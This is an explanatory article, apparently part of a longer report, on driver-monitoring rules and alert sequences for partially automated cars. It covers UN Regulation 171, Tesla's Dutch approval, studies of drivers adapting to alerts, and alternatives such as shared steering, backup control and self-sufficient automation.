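UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for partial automation in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and the automation may switch on only if the monitoring works. The next table shows how late a car travelling above 10 km/h may take each step under the regulation's original version. Carmakers may set earlier times or skip steps.

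| Step | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Alert telling the driver to take control immediately | 13 s | – |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |
| Lockout until the next time the car starts | After a second such stop, at the latest | After a second such stop, at the latest |

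In the San Antonio crash, the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 400 m. Suppose a driver travelling at 120 km/h looks away just as such a vehicle comes into view. The first request comes after five seconds, when the car has covered 167 m and 233 m remain. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes fully needs about 112 m to stop. If the driver responds only to the stronger request, 133 m are left, which is barely enough. The alert to take control would come after the crash, because it comes at 18 seconds and a car at that speed covers 600 m in that time.

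If the vehicle is only 150 m away when the driver looks down, even the first request comes too late. Requests timed this way can end a long distraction, but they do little about a badly timed three-second glance. The later steps mainly help when the driver is asleep, ill or ignoring the requests.

Like Ford's system, the UN regulation allows drivers to look away for five seconds, and a look back as short as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention. A system that applied only these two limits could have rated the San Antonio driver attentive, as Ford's did. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back, but lets them choose the method. Adding up the time spent looking away, as the system in Nkusi's simulated commutes did, would solve much of this problem.

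Carmakers could also warn drivers sooner, but drivers have good reasons to look away briefly, and a warning at every long look in the mirror would soon annoy them. Mueller and colleagues explain that designers start with mild alerts partly to avoid annoying drivers and partly because a sudden loud alert might make them swerve or brake hard.

The car slows down to make any crash less severe and to put pressure on drivers who are simply ignoring the alerts. Most cars keep steering while they slow, because the driver may not be steering. Stopping in a lane with moving traffic is also dangerous, so the UN regulation requires cars that can propose or start their own lane changes to be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where that is safe.

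The Model 3's sequence had four stages, which Mueller's team labelled A1 to A4.

| Stage | What the driver saw | Sound | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Grey hands on a wheel, a text message and a flashing blue light | None | Kept driving |
| A2 | Red hands, with the light flashing faster | One short tone | Kept driving |
| A3 | Red hands, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Kept driving |
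| A4 | Large red hands in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

Tesla varied the timing with the driver's behaviour and the traffic, and sometimes skipped the early stages, so the sequence has no fixed timing to compare with the UN limits. Its lockout was stricter because it came after the first emergency slowdown instead of the second. But the first alert was silent and appeared on a screen beside the steering wheel, so a driver looking at a phone could easily miss it.

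### What drivers learn from the alerts

Mueller and colleagues lent these cars to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The drivers had 90 minutes of training first. They received 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips with Autopilot, about three per trip.

Drivers usually responded in time to stop the alerts from escalating. On 72 occasions they were too slow, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, according to The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*. Drivers responded faster as the weeks passed, and escalations and lockouts became less common.

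Over the same month, however, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they triggered more first-stage alerts. Mueller's team concluded that the drivers had learned the sequence of alerts and found "windows of opportunity" between them. In an earlier survey, many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. Such drivers have a reason to answer each alert promptly and then go back to what they were doing.

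So the alerts did change the behaviour that the car measured, as drivers became better at applying the small force it required on the wheel. Using a camera to check that drivers look at the road encourages a more useful behaviour, though drivers could presumably learn the timing of those checks as well.

The study has limits. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, Tesla updated the cars' software repeatedly, and nobody drove without the reminders for comparison. Some of the extra distraction may have come from drivers getting used to the car, as in Strayer's study. Without the reminders, the drivers might have looked away even more.

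The four-week Volvo study by Reagan and colleagues raised a similar concern. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the most distracted of the study's three groups did something other than drive for more than 30% of the time the automation was on.

The adaptation also makes response time a less useful measure of a driver's readiness. In the Swedish test-track experiments, drivers who responded slowly to reminders were more likely to hit the object later, so a car could use slow responses as a sign that its driver is not ready. After a month of practice, though, drivers may respond quickly only because they know the routine.

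### Looking at the road and understanding it

The main objection to relying on cameras is that drivers can look ahead while thinking about something else, especially if they believe the car has the situation under control. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, raises this objection in its *Briefing* on the UN rules. The regulation's introduction also states that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish experiments, in which nearly all the drivers who hit the object had their eyes on the road.

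But many people crash because they are not looking, and a camera can measure that. Markkula and colleagues sorted 264 recorded crashes and near-crashes by the driver's gaze. In 142 of them (54%), the driver looked back at the road only after the vehicle ahead was already looming strongly. Drivers in the simulated commutes looked away about 20% of the time. If looking away had nothing to do with danger, the two shares should be closer. The comparison is rough because they come from very different kinds of driving, but the gap is wide and the mechanism is plain, since drivers don't brake for a vehicle they have not seen.

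Gaze mattered somewhat even on the Swedish track. The drivers who crashed had looked at the road less than the others just before the object appeared, though a five-second timer would probably have flagged few of them.

Gaze monitoring is useful, and a stricter version would be more useful. But a driver who passes the camera's test may still be waiting for the car to brake. This limitation matters most when regulators accept a camera as a reason to let the car do more or the driver do less.

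### Ratings and changing rules

Safety raters put pressure on carmakers without legal power over them. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) describes how the institute tests and rates the features that help drivers use partial automation properly. Because the rating covers these safeguards, a car that steers well can still score poorly if it lets its driver stop paying attention. In Europe, the crash-test programme Euro NCAP has a separate protocol for assisted driving, which treats adaptive cruise control and lane centring as a single "assisted mode".

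The UN rules are becoming more permissive. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed amendments that let a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). The working party sent the amendments on for a vote in June. A further proposal from April, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads as well.

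According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these cars too close to automated ones. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied, without saying whether such evidence existed, that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the last one. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations.

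China was writing its own standard at the time, the one that takes effect in January 2027.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In the European Union, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before carmakers can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it again immediately. Sensors monitor their eyes and hands, and drivers who are repeatedly inattentive temporarily lose access to the system.

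The approval includes exemptions from current law. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, explains that existing rules do not fully fit software that works as one system instead of a set of separate functions. It also says that the driver's active monitoring and intervention are central to how the system is meant to work.

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in the Dutch parliament in June, mentions over 1,000 test runs and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. RDW compared test vehicles using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. If trained staff drove the test vehicles, they probably supervised more closely than an owner would after several months of use, and the comparison would not show the kind of adaptation that Mueller's team found.

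By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million km on Dutch roads without any "relevant incidents", a term RDW did not define. Even if that means no serious crashes, 24 million km can only show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once every 8 million km. Ordinary drivers in western Europe drive much farther than that between fatal crashes. RDW has required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, which should give a clearer picture in time. Outsiders will have trouble checking that picture because, as Popa reports, RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

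In April, RDW said that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

Other countries have since got Tesla to make changes. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. It also lowered the maximum by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the old setting allowed 150 km/h, and a car needs more than twice the distance to brake from that speed as from 100 km/h. The original version of Regulation 171 forbids carmakers from offering any such default offset.

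In November, the Dutch regulator RDW approved earlier warnings for inattentive Tesla drivers and a requirement that they hold the wheel above 130 km/h. A driver who is distracted while the car is performing a manoeuvre now immediately gets a full violation. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* contrasts this with the United States, where Tesla has relaxed its reminders and drivers may go hands-free at any speed. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would soon, in effect, allow texting at the wheel, which is illegal in 49 states.

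An American congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep (Popa 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos cannot show how common this is, but they are worrying because closed eyes should be much easier for a camera to detect than a wandering mind.

Eleven EU countries, including the Netherlands, now accept the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Committee meetings in June and October ended without a vote. The next meeting is on December 15, 2026, after a postponement that Reuters reported in *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The meeting's draft agenda lists a "possible vote". Germany has said it will vote in favour. France will not authorise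 the system as it stands, but has too few people to block approval alone. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and so will the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority. Tens of thousands of drivers would then have to steer for themselves again after months of supervising the system.

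## Other ways to divide control between driver and car

Driver monitoring is meant to make people better at supervising a car that drives itself. Designers could also change the driver's job. The driver and the car could steer together, the driver could drive with the car as backup, the car could show what it is about to do, or the car could take full responsibility wherever it can drive unaided.

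### Steering together

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel at the same time. Partial automation mostly uses traded control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) that in traded control, the person and the machine do the same task at different times. With shared control, drivers keep their hands on the wheel and feel every correction. They can relax and let the wheel turn if they agree with a correction, or hold it still or turn it back if they disagree.

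In its simplest form, the motor behaves like a spring:

torque from the motor = k × (θ_car − θ)

Here θ_car is the wheel angle the software has calculated for its path, θ is the actual angle, and k is the stiffness. The motor pushes harder the further the wheel is from the calculated angle. In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues added a second term that increases the torque the longer the difference lasts.

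A driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, which gets stiffer as the muscles tense. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

θ = (k × θ_car + k_driver × θ_driver) / (k + k_driver)

Suppose the software calculates an angle of 10 degrees to the left to avoid something the driver has not seen, while the driver steers straight ahead. The motor's stiffness is 0.2 newton metres (Nm) per degree.

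| Driver's grip | Driver's stiffness | Wheel settles at | Torque the driver feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.05 Nm per degree | 8° left | 0.4 Nm |
| Firm | 0.6 Nm per degree | 2.5° left | 1.5 Nm |

The firm driver overrides most of the correction but still feels a clear pull to the left. Designers can limit the torque so that the driver can always overpower it. The system in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) applied at most 5 Nm, which on a wheel 38 cm across feels like a 2.7 kg weight hanging from one side of the rim.

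Shared steering can also fail when the driver and the software steer in opposite directions around an obstacle. If the software steers 10 degrees left and the driver steers 10 degrees right with equal stiffness, the wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle, which either of them alone would have missed. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) describes a simulation in which the two commands cancelled out like this. The disagreement was much smaller when the motor's stiffness changed in response to the driver's.

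### What the steering experiments found

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked 11 people to steer a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. Two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others to the software, and the participants knew this. When they drove without the software, participants hit every obstacle they couldn't see, or 20% of the total.

| Arrangement | Hit when only the software could detect it | Hit when only the driver could see it | Hit when both could | All obstacles hit |
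|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steering | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 198 | 1.8% |
| Software steers, driver takes over with a button | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 5 of 198 | 3.0% |
| Driver steers, software takes over by force | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 3 of 198 | 6.7% |

Shared steering had the fewest hits, but the three arrangements did not differ statistically significantly overall. The clearest result was that forced takeovers often failed when the driver could not see the obstacle. The drivers probably resisted a swerve that seemed pointless, as many did in the German Aerospace Center's experiments. Across the three arrangements, drivers hit nine obstacles that both they and the software could detect, although neither had hit any of these when driving alone.

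Shared steering may also help when the software makes a mistake. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator while the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. They compared shared steering with traded control, in which the software stopped steering once the driver applied a small torque to the wheel. With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner, applied less peak force and kept a longer time to collision.

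The faster reactions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers detected a response differently in each version. With shared steering, they counted any opposing torque above a threshold, which a driver could produce just by holding the wheel firmly. The longer time to collision is better evidence, since it depends on where the car went. Conflict between the driver's torque and the motor's did not differ significantly across versions.

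De Winter and Dodou argue that the important test of shared control is what happens in dangerous situations, when driver and car disagree or the support suddenly stops. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an emergency test by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with shared steering and 21.2% of the time without shared steering.

When support stops suddenly, there are after-effects because drivers have got used to the motor doing part of the work. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulator experiment in which 32 people drove at 100 km/h with different kinds of guidance. The researchers switched the guidance off without warning just before a bend. The table gives the drivers' average maximum distance from the centre of the lane.

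| Guidance | Similar bend, guidance on | Bend after guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car was heading more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Stronger guidance kept the car closer to the centre of the lane while it was on, but left drivers further from the centre when it stopped. This after-effect was brief, and a car 1.8 m wide had 0.9 m to spare on each side of the lane. Guidance that acted only near the edge of the lane caused no clear after-effect, probably because the drivers had been steering themselves most of the time.

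Stiffer steering guidance involves a similar trade-off. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, note that it improves performance but increases conflict with the driver and makes drivers like the system less. In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, guidance that anticipated bends reduced conflict by 70% and steering effort by 81% in a simulator. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, made lane changes smoother with a lane-keeping system that weakened its guidance when it detected conflict with the driver.

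Some cars on sale allow a little shared steering. Ford's and Nissan's partial automation stays on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stops centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners, who watched videos of a car passing a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely if the pickup had been weaving.

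People do not always do what they say in a survey, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. But the result has a plausible explanation, since drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to switch the system back on.

With shared steering, the driver loses the comfort of hands-free driving and gets no help when waiting for the car to brake. A pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot could extend shared control to speed. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control in front of students for ten years, and concluded that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

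### The car as backup

Automatic emergency braking backs up the driver, but it normally acts only in the last seconds before a collision. A broader backup system could take control as soon as the driver stops watching the road.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested switching control of the steering according to whether drivers were looking at the road. In a simulator, 31 people drove at 70 km/h and repeatedly changed a CD while an eye tracker checked whether they were looking at the road. In the backup version, the car took over the steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds and returned it after the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the "forced manual" version, the car normally steered but handed control to drivers when they looked away, an extreme form of switching off automation to punish inattention.

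| | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of drivers' largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Median workload, out of 100 | 47 | 32 | 47 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The backup did best on all three measures, while forced manual steering made people drive just when they were looking at something else. But the test was easy for the backup, because the road had no traffic or obstacles and the software steered perfectly. Drivers also looked away more when they had the backup, which did no harm in this test but would matter if the backup could fail.

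In a 2020 study, Cabrall and colleagues gave 91 students a memory task on a laptop beside a simple driving simulator. Some supervised partial automation, some drove with a backup and some drove unaided. During each drive of under three minutes, a fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle blocked the lane, and the researchers programmed the automation to fail by driving straight into both.

The supervising drivers made no response to 16 of 52 hazards (31%), while the drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 of 102 (3%). Drivers with a backup looked away from the road 54% of the time, about as much as the unaided drivers (53%). The supervising drivers looked away 75% of the time.

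These figures, which favour backup, count attempts to avoid the hazards rather than crashes. Drivers with a backup hit 45 of the 102 hazards, while the unaided drivers hit none of 24. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to steer clear but could not get control back from the car. Malfunctions in the experimental system caused another 18. The researchers also judged the backup drivers' awareness by watching them, but checked the supervisors' responses in the steering and braking records.

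The main flaw was in how the car returned control. Drivers had to look at the road for four seconds before regaining control, twice as long as the researchers had intended. The motorcycle came into view only about two seconds ahead, so even a driver who looked up immediately could be too late. A usable backup would need an override that works as soon as the driver steers or brakes and that distinguishes a deliberate input from a startled one.

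The study also compared two rules for when the car should take over. Under the first, the car took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. The second also required the car to be heading off the road or towards a collision. The second rule cut the time under automatic control from 56% to 17%, and drivers were more satisfied with it when the car displayed its status.

Drivers hit 33 of 50 hazards under the second rule and 12 of 52 under the first. That comparison is unreliable because the first rule also slowed the car more often. Drivers under the first rule covered 1,937 m on average, and the motorcycle was roughly 2,300 m along the route, so many of them may never have reached it.

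The researchers hid the backup from half of its users, reasoning that people cannot rely on something they don't know about. Hiding it made no significant difference, but three minutes gave people little time to start relying on it. An owner would probably discover the backup within weeks, perhaps when the car unexpectedly took over the steering.

### Showing what the car is about to do

A display could show a supervising driver which objects the car has detected, what it plans to do next, or both. If a broken-down van ahead is missing from the screen, the driver has a reason to brake without waiting to see whether the car will.

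Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h normally brakes at 3 m/s² for a stopped van, starting about 156 m away. If it doesn't start braking there, a driver who can brake at 9 m/s² has 3.4 seconds to notice and react. If the car displayed its planned braking three seconds ahead, the driver would have 6.4 seconds from the moment the signal failed to appear.

The driver has to notice that something is missing, though, which is harder than noticing an alarm. The display must also show whether the car will brake. A line marking the car's planned path looks the same whether the car will stop behind the van or drive into it, unless the line also shows where the car will slow down. Even a picture of the van may falsely reassure the driver, because the software can detect an object but not with enough confidence to brake for it, as happened in the Philadelphia crash.

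Some evidence, such as the experiment that projected the car's planned path onto the windscreen, suggests that displays help, but the redesigned displays tested in Gothenburg did not reduce mode confusion. In the 2018 backup experiment, three of the 31 drivers complained about the bar that showed whether the automation was on, and drivers busy with the CD player could hardly watch it.

A screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road, and at 110 km/h a car travels 31 m during a one-second glance. Drivers can feel a gentle pull on the steering wheel without looking away. Some of George's participants said such a pull helped them understand what the car was doing, but they found strong or jerky forces intrusive.

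### Making the car its own fallback

The most radical option is to stop relying on the driver as a backup. When a Level 3 car cannot continue, it still asks its driver to take over, but a Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop.

Such a car needs enough spare sensing, computing, steering and braking to stop safely after a part fails. It also has to recognise fog, ice or unfamiliar roadworks before it can no longer drive safely in them, and find a place to stop where it will not endanger other traffic.

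It must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it needs at a speed v, in metres per second, is:

distance = 0.5v + v²/8

A car that can reliably detect a stopped vehicle 150 m away can drive at up to 118 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts that distance to 60 m, the car has to slow to 72 km/h. Human drivers often go too fast to stop within the distance they can see, so a car that follows this rule may hold up traffic or lead impatient drivers to overtake it.

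George and colleagues note that early deployments of fully automated vehicles have reduced some types of crash. We can infer little from this about a private car whose owner drives part of each trip, because the conditions in which that car is permitted to drive itself end somewhere on the route, and the owner has to take over there or stay parked.

Such a takeover need not be urgent. If the car can wait in a lay-by, its driver has as long as they need to put down a book and look around. Sudden changes in conditions are harder to handle. If heavy snow starts on a bridge with no hard shoulder, the car may have to either keep driving in conditions it was not designed for or stop in a traffic lane. A passenger who is drunk or cannot drive would not be able to take over safely.

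Mode confusion also remains possible in any car that people sometimes drive themselves. Someone used to sleeping on the motorway while the car drives may one day fall asleep with only partial automation on. Designers could reduce that risk by offering fewer modes, or by preventing the car from moving until the person has clearly accepted control.

Manufacturers would probably automate driving in the easiest conditions first, leaving people to drive mainly in snow, in heavy rain and on complicated roads, with less practice than they have now. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink found little experimental evidence on whether automation erodes skills, possibly because researchers would have to persuade one group to go without the automation for a long time while another group used it. Older laboratory work suggests that people retain continuous skills such as steering fairly well but forget step-by-step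 procedures sooner. An owner who rarely drives might therefore still hold a lane well but forget how to take control from the car.
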